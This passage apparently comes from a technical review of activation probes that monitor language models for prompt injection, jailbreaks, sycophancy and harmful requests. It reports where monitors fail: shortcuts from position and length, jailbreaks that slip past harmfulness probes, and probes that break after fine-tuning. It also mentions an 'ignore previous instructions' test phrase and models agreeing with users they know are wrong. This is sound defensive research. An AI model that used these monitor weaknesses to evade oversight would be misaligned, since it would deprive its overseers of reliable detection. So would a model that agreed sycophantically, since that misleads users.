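In Qwen3-8B, the agent often failed to defend itself against injections that the probe had detected. Dong and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4, to review the agent's reasoning at 634 steps where the probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47.0% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the risk but the agent did not act on it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk, and the agent defended itself in only 22.1%. Probes trained to predict whether an attack would succeed were less accurate than those trained to detect whether an injection was present,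 with AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891 on the held-out tests, compared with 0.959 to 0.976. Gupta and Tembey cite a similar result from *BASIS* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), in which an injection detector scored 1.000 across six models but only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. Probes trained on success reached 0.953.

Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors that use different methods and together cover all three kinds of signal. They fitted each detector separately to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

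**PIShield** is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. It uses the layer that works best in each model, which was layer 24 in Qwen and layer 20 in Gemma.

**Attention Tracker** uses attention heads instead of the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that weigh how much each earlier token should contribute to the current one. Some heads attend less to the user's task when an injection is present. To find these heads, Gupta and Tembey compared 30 normal sentences with 30 that ended in a crude order to ignore previous instructions. They kept 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. For a new prompt, each head's focus is its attention to the task divided by its total attention to the task and the outside text. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the task and 0.1 to an email, its focus is 0.75. The detector's score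 is one minus the average focus, or 0.25 if all the heads behave this way.

The other three were the exposure probe from Dong and colleagues, an adaptation of the role probes, and J-lens. The adapted role probe measures how much outside text resembles a system prompt. J-lens translates activations into words the model might be about to use and checks for words such as "injection" and "fraud". The gap in the table is the AUROC on successful attacks minus the AUROC on failed ones.

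| Detector | Overall, Qwen | Overall, Gemma | Gap, Qwen | Gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.935 | −0.261 | −0.159 |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.711 | −0.096 | −0.269 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.707 | +0.259 | +0.251 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.770 | +0.190 | +0.046 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.683 | +0.061 | +0.239 |

The exposure probe ranked first on Qwen but last on Gemma, partly because the mix of attacks differed, with 40% succeeding on Qwen and only 28% on Gemma. At Qwen's success rate, with the AUROC for each kind of attack unchanged, the exposure probe would have scored about 0.71 on Gemma, and J-lens would have come last at 0.68. PIShield would still have led by a wide margin. The exposure probe's test was also harder than PIShield's on both models, because the probe was trained on AgentDojo and tested on prompts in a different format.

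The signs of the gaps, by contrast, agree across the two models for all five detectors. PIShield and J-lens do better on failed attacks, and the other three do better on successful ones. If the signs were random, all five would match one time in 32, or somewhat more often because the detectors are not independent. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that an obvious injection is easy both to recognise and to resist, whereas attention shifts towards outside text when that text is shaping the reply. This would make the relation between signals and outcomes similar in the two models. But the attacks themselves could also be the cause. If subtle attacks succeed more often in every model, a detector of obvious attacks will do worse on successful ones in every model. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length and attack type may contribute.

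Attention Tracker's score is a share of attention, so it has the same meaning in every model and does not depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. On Qwen, successful attacks averaged 0.808 and failed attacks averaged 0.475. On Gemma, the averages were 0.771 and 0.522. An engineer still has to find the right attention heads in each new model, but 60 short sentences were enough to do so.

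### What a probe can learn from position and length

The main objection to these studies is that a probe can pass the usual test without detecting injections. Suppose an agent has to pay a bill and opens it at the second step. The bill contains the attacker's command, so the second step is labeled positive and the steps before and after it are labeled negative. A probe could classify all of them correctly by flagging a step whenever it is the second one and the agent has just read a long file.

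Kale and Vishwanath applied Dong and colleagues' method to six models from four families on AgentDojo. They trained a classifier on seven numbers that require no access to the model. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number and the count of tool outputs so far, and three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. With only the four position numbers, it reached 0.80 to 0.86. Dong and colleagues' results for eight models, 0.934 to 0.979, fall in the range of the full classifier.

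Testing on new data does not rule out reliance on a shortcut if the new data contain the same one. Dong and colleagues argued that their probes relied less on shortcuts as the training set grew, because the gap between training and held-out scores narrowed. A narrowing gap is evidence against shortcuts that exist only in the training data. But AgentDojo puts injections at predictable points in all four applications, so a probe that relied on position would show little or no gap. The same doubt applies to several of the more impressive results. For example, on Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on English conversations scored 0.940 on Chinese ones, but translation leaves the order of the steps largely unchanged, so the probe could still have relied on position.

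Li, Fan and Zhuang had raised this concern earlier in 2026 in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, a case study of one agent that reads web pages as both images and text. Kale and Vishwanath report that a baseline using only metadata scored a perfect 1.000 in that study. Li and colleagues proposed comparing attacked and clean runs at the same step.

Probes can also learn which dataset an example came from. If an engineer pools several collections, one mostly attacks and another mostly ordinary customer emails, a probe that recognises each collection's style will look accurate whenever the test examples come from the same collections. **Leave-one-dataset-out testing** prevents this by training on all the collections but one, testing on that one and repeating the process for each. Gupta and Tembey report that activation probes got substantially worse under this test in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie*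 (2026). However, the test would not have exposed the problem in AgentDojo if every collection had placed its injections at similar points.

### Matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath built harmless test cases that differ as little as possible from an attack. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same task without the injection. In a check on four models, 85% to 89% of pairs were identical, token for token, apart from the injected text. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting, including a header that labels the message as coming from the user, but replaces the command with harmless news, such as a meeting moved to Friday. A third kind contains an instruction meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Kale and Vishwanath also removed the formatting from real attacks to test whether a probe would still detect the command alone.

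They then added clean twins, look-alikes and bare commands to the training data, along with every other moment of the clean runs, and trained new probes. The human-directed instructions appeared only in the tests. These are the median percentages that the probes flagged at the default threshold:

| Test case | Standard, familiar apps | Matched, familiar apps | Standard, new apps | Matched, new apps |
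|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Instruction to a human | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Bare command (a real attack) | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The standard probes detected more than position. In familiar applications, they ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven numbers. Matched training raised the median to 0.98, with every model at 0.96 or above. All six models therefore carry a signal that depends on the injected text.

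Each addition mainly reduced a different error. Adding clean twins alone cut the share of twins that a probe flagged from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. With look-alikes alone, it flagged only 12% of look-alikes but 37% of twins. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding twins, which confirms that the match in position matters. The improvement was also partly specific to one template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the matched probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications.

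In new applications, the matched probes' scores fell for all kinds of input. False alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the probes caught only 58% of bare commands. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications, matched probes caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and standard probes caught 80%. When it was set to flag 1% of the new application's own traffic, matched probes caught 74% and standard probes caught 87%. A threshold that strict is higher than most clean twins' scores, so it hides much of the standard probes' weakness.

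The extra training data enlarged the training set by only roughly a tenth. Collecting the runs and extracting activations for all six models took about 170 hours on a single high-end processor. Much of the work is in building the harmless cases, which requires repeating the same tasks without attacks and writing believable look-alikes. The same tasks and texts can then be used for any model, but each model has to process them afresh.

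Matched negatives also change which layer works best. Dong and colleagues found the best layers of Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B near the end of each model. When Kale and Vishwanath compared attacks with matched clean inputs in new applications, the middle layer did best in all three. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore come from the choice of negatives.

### What recurs from model to model

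Even with matched negatives, the signal may not involve much understanding. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple filter on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, without using a language model. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, it separated attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probes did. The probes did better mainly on bare commands in new applications, where they scored 0.85 and the filter scored 0.78. Every language model has to represent the words it reads, so a probe that relies on typical attack wording would work in all six models even if they shared no concept of an injection.

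Results varied widely between models. Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold in the new applications so that the matched probe flagged 5% of clean twins. The probes then caught from 96% of attacks in Qwen3-8B down to 31% in Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the same developer. Part of this gap comes from their rule for choosing a layer, which favoured the middle of the model. That suited Qwen3-8B but lowered AUROC by 0.08 in Qwen3.5-9B. The two models may also represent injections differently.

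A high score in every model would not show that the models share a signal either. One model could have a direction for "this passage gives an order" and another could have a direction for "this passage has nothing to do with the task". If every attack in a benchmark is an irrelevant order, and every harmless passage is relevant and gives no order, a probe on either direction would score 1.0. The probes would disagree only about relevant orders and irrelevant remarks, which the benchmark doesn't contain. Kale and Vishwanath's instructions to human readers come closest to such a test, and matched probes flagged between 27% and 53% of them, depending on the model. That spread could come from differences in how well the default threshold suits each probe, as well as in what the probes detect.

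The studies therefore show that training a probe on nearly any current open model can find a usable injection signal. They can't show that the signal is the same across models, because each new probe finds whatever separates the examples in its own model. Any shortcut in the shared benchmark would also appear in every model, and it might even survive a transfer from one model to another.

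## Whether different kinds of manipulation share a direction inside one model

The angles between directions inside each model give some evidence of whether different models share a signal. Suppose the cosine between an injection direction and a jailbreak direction is 0.8 in Llama and also 0.8 in Qwen. These cosines can be compared across models, although the directions themselves cannot, because rotating a model's whole activation space changes every direction in it but not the angles between them.

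Take toy models A and B again, where B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees. In A, the injection direction is (1, 0) and the jailbreak direction is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.8. In B, the same directions are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is still 0.8, even though the cosine between A's injection direction and B's is 0. Any rotation Q preserves dot products because QᵀQ = I (the identity matrix), so (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b for any directions a and b.

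The match is only approximate for real models, because maps between them also stretch some axes more than others, which changes the angles. So small differences between two models' cosines mean little. Equal cosines don't prove much either, because the angle between two directions could be the same in both models even if the directions track quite different things in each.

### Testing for a common axis

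Ten kinds of attack give 45 pairwise cosines, so it helps to reduce them to one number. Engineers usually ask whether the directions are low-rank, meaning that they lie mostly along one or a few axes. To test this, they compute a mean difference for each of k attack types, scale each to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix D. The product D·Dᵀ is then a k-by-k table of cosines with ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to k, and the largest one divided by k is the share of the directions' total squared length that lies along the best single axis.

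If every pair of the three attack types has the same cosine c, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise cosines is 1 + 2c and the other two are 1 − c.

| Cosine between each pair | Eigenvalues | Share on one axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 53% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |

If the directions for the three types of manipulation had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.8, a single direction would capture most of all three. At 0.3, the share captured by a single direction is still above half, but three perpendicular directions would already give 33%. The baseline for k directions is 1/k, so the share means little without knowing how many directions were compared.

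### Jailbreaks that differ in meaning

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared the activations that different jailbreaks produce in seven models. Many jailbreaks work on four of them (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), but most fail on the other three, which are Llama models. For each type of jailbreak that worked on a model, the researchers took the average activation on harmful requests with the jailbreak added and subtracted the average on the same requests without it. They measured activations at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. The resulting vector describes how a jailbreak changes a harmful request, not how a jailbreak differs from harmless text.

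In the four susceptible models, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity, with model averages between 0.49 and 0.66. Each model had 12 to 14 vectors. If they are scaled to equal length, these averages imply that at least half to two-thirds of their total squared length lies along one axis, compared with 7% to 8% for perpendicular vectors.

That comparison is too generous, because all the vectors in a model start from nearly the same point, the average activation on plain harmful requests. In a space with many dimensions, three unrelated points tend to form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the cosine of its 60-degree angles is 0.5. Jailbreak types with nothing in common could therefore produce an average cosine of about 0.5. Ball and colleagues found much lower cosines between the jailbreak vectors and two other vectors, one for happiness and one for translating requests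 into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak. But the happiness vector doesn't share the starting point, and a translation may move the activation only a short way, which would also lower the cosine.

Steering provides better evidence. The researchers took jailbreaks that had succeeded, 20 of each type in the susceptible models, and subtracted one type's vector from the activation at every token while the model replied. Averaged over all types, each vector left at most 14% of the jailbreaks working in each of these four models, while a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working. In the Llama models, the jailbreak vectors left at most 18% working and the random vectors left 57% to 85%, but these tests used only two or three types of jailbreak and 37 to 50 examples per model.

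A vector from one type of jailbreak can therefore counter other types in models of several families and sizes. As with Joad and colleagues' refusal directions, this is stronger evidence of a common effect than of a common direction. The intervention was also fairly blunt, lowering Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

Some of the common effect comes from weakening the model's own signal that a request is harmful. Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites of them, and the jailbreak vectors pointed partly against it in every susceptible model except MPT. Removing that component barely lowered the cosines between the jailbreak vectors, but it made the vectors much worse at countering jailbreaks in six of the seven models, where 30% to 58% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 0% to 14% before the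 removal. In MPT, the share rose only from 5% to 7%, so its jailbreak vectors probably work in some other way. The cosines between jailbreak vectors didn't show this difference between model families.

If jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal, a probe trained on plain harmful requests should miss many jailbreaks. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The probes used the last token of the prompt and caught about 95% of plain harmful requests. When the same requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, the probes caught 72% in Llama, 87% in Mistral and 64% in OLMo. The average difference between the missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts lay 96% to 98% outside the part of the activation space that the probes used. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would lie about 98% outside it, so the probes could detect almost none of this difference.

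The harmfulness signal was still present earlier in the prompt. In all 279 missed jailbreaks where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe flagged the request's tokens. But a rule that flags a prompt whenever any token scores high also flagged every harmless prompt in a test set designed to sound harmful.

### Injections and jailbreaks together

Published cosine similarities between an injection direction and a jailbreak direction in the same model are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from training a probe on some attacks and testing it on others.

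Different types of injection seem to have a good deal in common. In *BASIS* (2026), Qin and colleagues trained a probe on each of six types of injection in Qwen3-8B and tested it on the other five. The log-loss on those five, a penalty for giving low probability to the right answer, was typically 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for guessing. However, these probes use the model's attention, so the result doesn't show whether the six types share a direction in the residual stream.

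Training one probe on injections and jailbreaks together can't show whether they share a direction, because a linear probe can add several directions up. If injections raise the first number in an activation and jailbreaks raise the second, a probe with weights (1, 1) detects both, though their directions are perpendicular. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on a mixture of 18 datasets containing jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and harmless text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models from three families, the drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations alone 89% of the time, so some of the apparent agreement between attacks was probably due to recognising datasets, a shortcut like the ones Kale and Vishwanath found in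 injection probes.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) come closest to a direct test. They combined 13 collections of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chat, and measured how well a direction learned from some attack sources detected attacks from a source they had left out. The AUROC was 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 in Qwen3.5 9B, but only 0.74 in Gemma 4 12B, where each source had a rather different direction.

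They then added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to label the input as malicious or benign, and took the activation at the end of that instruction. In Gemma, the AUROC on left-out sources rose to 0.93. The meaning of the labels made little difference. In a related test on Gemma, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.2 percentage points, and asking for an unexplained "A" or "B" raised it by 2.7. So the same attacks can have different directions or share one in the same model, depending on the text that follows them. Comparing Gemma with Llama using only the first measurement would have exaggerated the difference between them.

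Even a score of 0.96 doesn't establish that injections and jailbreaks share a direction, because the training data still contains injections from other sources when one source is left out. A cleaner experiment would train on jailbreaks alone and test on injections alone, then do the reverse, and report the cosine between the two directions in each model.

### Social pressure and planted hints

Research on social pressure is a separate literature, mostly about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user believes. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared two directions in each of six models. The "sycophancy" direction came from prompts in which a user answered a trivia question and asked whether the answer was correct. It was the average activation for wrong answers minus the average for right ones. The "lying" direction compared false statements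 with true ones, using prompts that asked the model whether a statement was true or false. The two sets of prompts used different facts.

| Model | Cosine | Shuffled-label threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Phi-4 14B (Microsoft) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
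| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Pandey set the thresholds by shuffling the labels 500 times, recomputing the cosine each time, and taking the value that 95% of the shuffled cosines fell below. These thresholds are far higher than the few hundredths expected from random directions, probably because activations vary mostly along a few axes, so even the averages of randomly labeled groups tend to differ along those axes. All six models exceed their thresholds, but Llama and Phi-4 do so narrowly. A cosine of 0.44, for example, is only 0.06 above a threshold of 0.38.

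The names of the directions are also a little misleading. The "sycophancy" direction separates users who are wrong from users who are right, whether or not the model then agrees with them. Both directions may therefore reflect a false claim in the prompt. Pandey argues that models register the error and agree anyway. When Pandey used contested opinions instead of facts, the direction for agreement had an absolute cosine similarity of less than 0.14 with the factual one. Pressure to accept a wrong fact and pressure to share an opinion seem to involve different directions, so a probe for one may miss the other. All of the prompts were single messages, so the experiments didn't test pressure that builds up over a conversation.

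Pandey also found that the attention heads that contribute most to one direction often contribute most to the other. Across 12 models from five developers, the two directions shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. But switching off the shared heads can have opposite effects in models with similar overlap. It raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81% in Gemma 2 2B and lowered it by 61 percentage points in Qwen3 8B.

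A high cosine between mean differences doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer, even inside one model. Probes that Pandey trained on the sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has the highest cosine in the table. Pandey also reports that the learned probe directions for the two tasks were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1, even though the mean differences were aligned. The two measures can disagree because a learned probe also picks up details specific to its own task.

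Nguyen and colleagues studied planted hints, which are closer to an attack, but their vectors concern whether the model mentions a hint, not whether one is present. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four vectors overlap. Based on the full table of cosines, one axis accounts for 59% of the total, compared with 25% if all four vectors were perpendicular.

The directions for different kinds of manipulation were not consistently aligned in Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3.5 9B. In Gemma 3 4B, one axis accounts for 48% of the eigenvalue total, but this comes mostly from two vectors with a cosine of −0.84. The eigenvalues don't depend on the vectors' signs, so two opposite directions count as sharing an axis, even though a probe built on one would rank examples of the other backwards.

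A common direction may not be limited to larger models, since most of the apparent difference between the models seems to come from the method. Each vector came from its own layer, anywhere from layer 3 to layer 33 in Gemma 3 4B, and Nguyen and colleagues call their method of choosing layers weak. When they instead built the vectors from template texts at a single middle layer, the average cosines were 0.88 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.71 in Qwen3.5 9B and 0.88 in Gemma 3 12B. These averages mean that at least 91%, 78% and 91% of the total lies on one axis. The templates may have inflated the cosines if they used similar wording for all four hints.

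### How token position and prompt format change the direction

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured this for plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks or injections, in 12 small models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3). Each family was tested in three versions: base, instruction-tuned, and instruction-tuned with the refusal direction removed from the weights. Directions learned from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated the two kinds of request with an average AUROC of 0.982. Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003, so harmful requests could still be detected in models that had lost much of their tendency to refuse them.

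Llorente-Saguer then computed the harm direction in two ways in the four instruction-trained models. One method used the activation at the prompt's last token, and the other used the largest value of each activation component across all the prompt's tokens. At the same layer of the same model, the two directions were on average 73 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.3), with a range of 63 to 78 degrees across the four families. Each direction still had an AUROC above 0.90 on the other kind of activation.

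If an engineer took an injection direction from the end of a tool output and a jailbreak direction from an average over the user's message, a cosine similarity of 0.3 between them would be hard to interpret.

Llorente-Saguer also tested for low rank by removing a direction from every activation and training a new probe on what was left. The new probe's AUROC averaged 0.60, down from about 0.98, when it used the largest values across tokens, and 0.78, down from 0.99, when it used the last token. Much of the signal therefore lay along one direction for each method. The direction seems to differ between methods, because removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC of probes based on the largest values by no more than 0.02.

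The format of the prompt also affects detection. Using the last token, Llorente-Saguer compared bare prompts with the same prompts wrapped in the markers that a chat model expects around a user's message. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probes detected 69% of harmful requests without the markers and 91% with them. Punctuation could also have distorted the results, because every prompt in one harmful dataset ended with a full stop and almost none in the harmless dataset did. Before Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, a classifier that checked only for it scored above 0.99.

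Further training can change the direction even when the method stays the same. The direction differed by 17 to 39 degrees between the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2, and by 73 degrees in Gemma 3. At a 1% false-positive rate, the direction from the base Gemma model detected 18% of harmful requests in the instruction-trained version, compared with 75% for that version's own direction.

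## Transfer within a family: size, fine-tuning and distillation

Developers make a chat model by training a base model's weights further, so an engineer can try the base model's probe on the chat model unchanged. Small and large versions of a model usually share a design and training data but not their starting weights. Moving a probe between two sizes takes a map or anchors.

A probe trained on one model can fail on a model derived from it, as Llorente-Saguer's results for Gemma 3 showed. That experiment didn't test injections, and neither did the others on related models, which covered harmful requests, personal information, refusal, the language of a reply, correct answers to quiz questions and misaligned behaviour.

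### Small updates to a deployed model

Developers often change a model after an engineer fits a probe to it. They may quantize it, storing each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. They may also fine-tune it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations (in artificial template texts), and unsafe requests in XSTest. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process, use the same alarming words as unsafe ones. Duan made 2,520 comparisons across 12 kinds of update, six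 layers and five training samples for each probe.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected the probes, perhaps because engineers design it to leave a model's outputs unchanged, a constraint fine-tuning doesn't have. The evidence is narrower than the number of comparisons suggests, because the second and third rows duplicate each other. Merging only adds LoRA's extra weights to the original ones, which gives practically the same model. Without the duplicates, the finding comes from four fine-tuning runs for each of two models.

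The damage depended heavily on what a probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for XSTest. These figures include quantization, which made up a third of the comparisons but caused only 16 of the 768 drops of this size. For fine-tuning alone, the share of probes that lost 0.05 or more is therefore at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for XSTest.

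Duan suggests the privacy probes did badly partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information. This can't be the main reason, because in a follow-up test these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including ones that trained the models on safety instead. Safety training also left the XSTest probes mostly intact, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe most closely related to it.

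As usual, AUROC understates the effect on a monitor that allows few false positives. The median probe for harmful requests lost 0.024 in AUROC, but the share of harmful requests it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

### A moved direction or a lost signal

When a probe stops working after an update, the model may have lost the signal or may only represent it in a different direction. Suppose a model's activation is (2, 0) for a text with personal information and (0, 0) for a text without it. The probe (1, 0) scores them 2 and 0. If an update changes both activations to (0, 0), no probe can separate the texts. But if the update rotates the activations by 90 degrees, they become (0, 2) and (0, 0). The old probe then scores both texts 0, but a new probe, (0, 1), scores them 2 and 0.

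Duan tested for this by training new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated activations still held enough information for the task. But a newly trained probe can't prove that the information was the same as before.

A second test avoids that problem by keeping the old probe. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of each model, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and used the original probe to score the mapped activations. Without labels, the map could not be fitted to distinguish prompts that contained personal information or harmful requests. The privacy probes still recovered to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the probes for harmful requests to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched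 pairs of activations made the probes much worse.

Fine-tuning most likely moved the original signal without destroying it, because the same fixed probe worked again after a correction applied to the whole activation space. No such correction could have restored an erased signal. Duan reports that 111 of 216 cases needed repair and that the method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its loss or ended above 0.70, so the averages for privacy and harmful requests are better evidence than the number of repairs.

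The two models also had somewhat similar weak points. The average changes in one model for each combination of update, layer and probe type predicted the ranking of changes in the other, with a correlation of about 0.64. Two models are too few to tell whether this pattern is general.

### Chat models and distilled reasoning models

Turning a base model into a chat or reasoning model takes far more training than a small LoRA update. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos trained XSTest probes on four base models (Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B). Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base, the developer's chat version and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on about 800,000 samples curated with its stronger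 model, DeepSeek-R1.

In each model, Tsatsos computed the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts. The direction of this difference turned by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82), but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts that the probes had not been trained on, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A turn of 35 degrees reduces a probe's performance only slightly. Suppose the scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.5 widths apart. If the direction then turns away from the probe by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the gap between the averages shrinks to cos θ times its original size.

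| Angle | Gap kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.96 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.95 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.93 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.81 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

Even this small loss may not occur, because a direction can turn by gaining a new component while keeping the old one. Suppose the mean difference is (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1) in its successor. The direction has turned by 27 degrees, but the probe (1, 0) gives a gap of 2 in both models. A new probe could do better by also using the second component.

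Probes trained directly on the successors scored higher than the base models' own probes in all eight cases. For example, the probe trained on the Qwen2.5 14B base model had an AUROC of 0.899 on that model and 0.926 on the chat version, but the chat version's own probe reached 0.951. Measured against the successors' own probes, the transferred ones retained 92% to 98% of the performance above chance, a loss that a comparison with the base model alone hides.

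Tsatsos also built 38 directions unrelated to safety, from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How", and found that distillation rotated many of them about as far as the safety direction. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to shift much of the activation space, not just the safety direction.

The AUROC stayed stable, but the probes' scores changed. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% of the same prompts in the distilled models. An operator who kept that threshold would have had many more false alarms.

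All four base models were versions of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, and Gemma may behave differently. Under the table's assumptions, the 73-degree turn that Llorente-Saguer found in Gemma 3 would leave only 29% of the gap. The two sets of angles aren't strictly comparable, because Tsatsos first divided each number in an activation by its usual spread in the base model to keep a few very large numbers from dominating the cosine. But the larger angle in Gemma coincided with a real failure, as Llorente-Saguer's direction also lost most of its ability to detect harmful requests at a low false-positive rate. Tsatsos cites another exception from a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, in which a dictionary of features learned from a base model described its chat version well for Mistral 7B but poorly for the first Gemma 2B.

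### Why a small update can do more damage than distillation

Oddly, LoRA broke many of Duan's probes, while distillation on 800,000 samples hardly affected Tsatsos's. This is partly because the two studies mostly measured different properties. Probes for personal information and harmful requests account for 76% of Duan's large drops. On XSTest, which both studies used, Duan's median change was only −0.005.

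However, XSTest probes sometimes perform worse after fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated Duan's XSTest experiment on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They fine-tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught short refusals of unsafe requests. Averaged over six layers, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.098 in the smaller model and by 0.048 to 0.081 in the larger one. These drops are well above Duan's median drop, even though both studies used Qwen2.5 7B. Averages are more sensitive than medians to a few layers where a probe fails badly, and Bakker and Louizos's training may also have changed the activations more.

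The token position is another likely cause. Duan, like Bakker and Louizos, used the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model's reply. Training a model to refuse probably has a strong effect there. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of each prompt and left out the chat markers. In a small check by Duan, probes lost 0.082 when they used the model's response and 0.030 with the prompt, so position can matter.

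The choice of layer probably matters less. Tsatsos used whichever layer worked best on the training prompts, whereas the other studies used fixed layers, ranging from near the start of the model to much deeper. But when Tsatsos tested simple mean-difference classifiers at every layer, the worst loss was only 0.030. None of the three studies varied all of these choices separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference between their results. The amount of training evidently doesn't reliably predict whether a probe will still work afterwards.

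Bakker and Louizos reduced the losses to between 0.001 and 0.042 by combining the six layers and describing each activation by its angles to a fixed set of anchor texts. The anchors alone don't explain the improvement, because in the 7B model, anchored probes that used one layer at a time had larger losses than ordinary probes after all four types of fine-tuning. Combining layers may help because a shift in any one layer then affects the result less.

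The anchored probes compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations from the original model. This comparison makes sense only because the two versions still had roughly the same coordinates. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model did not consistently help.

### From a small model to a larger one

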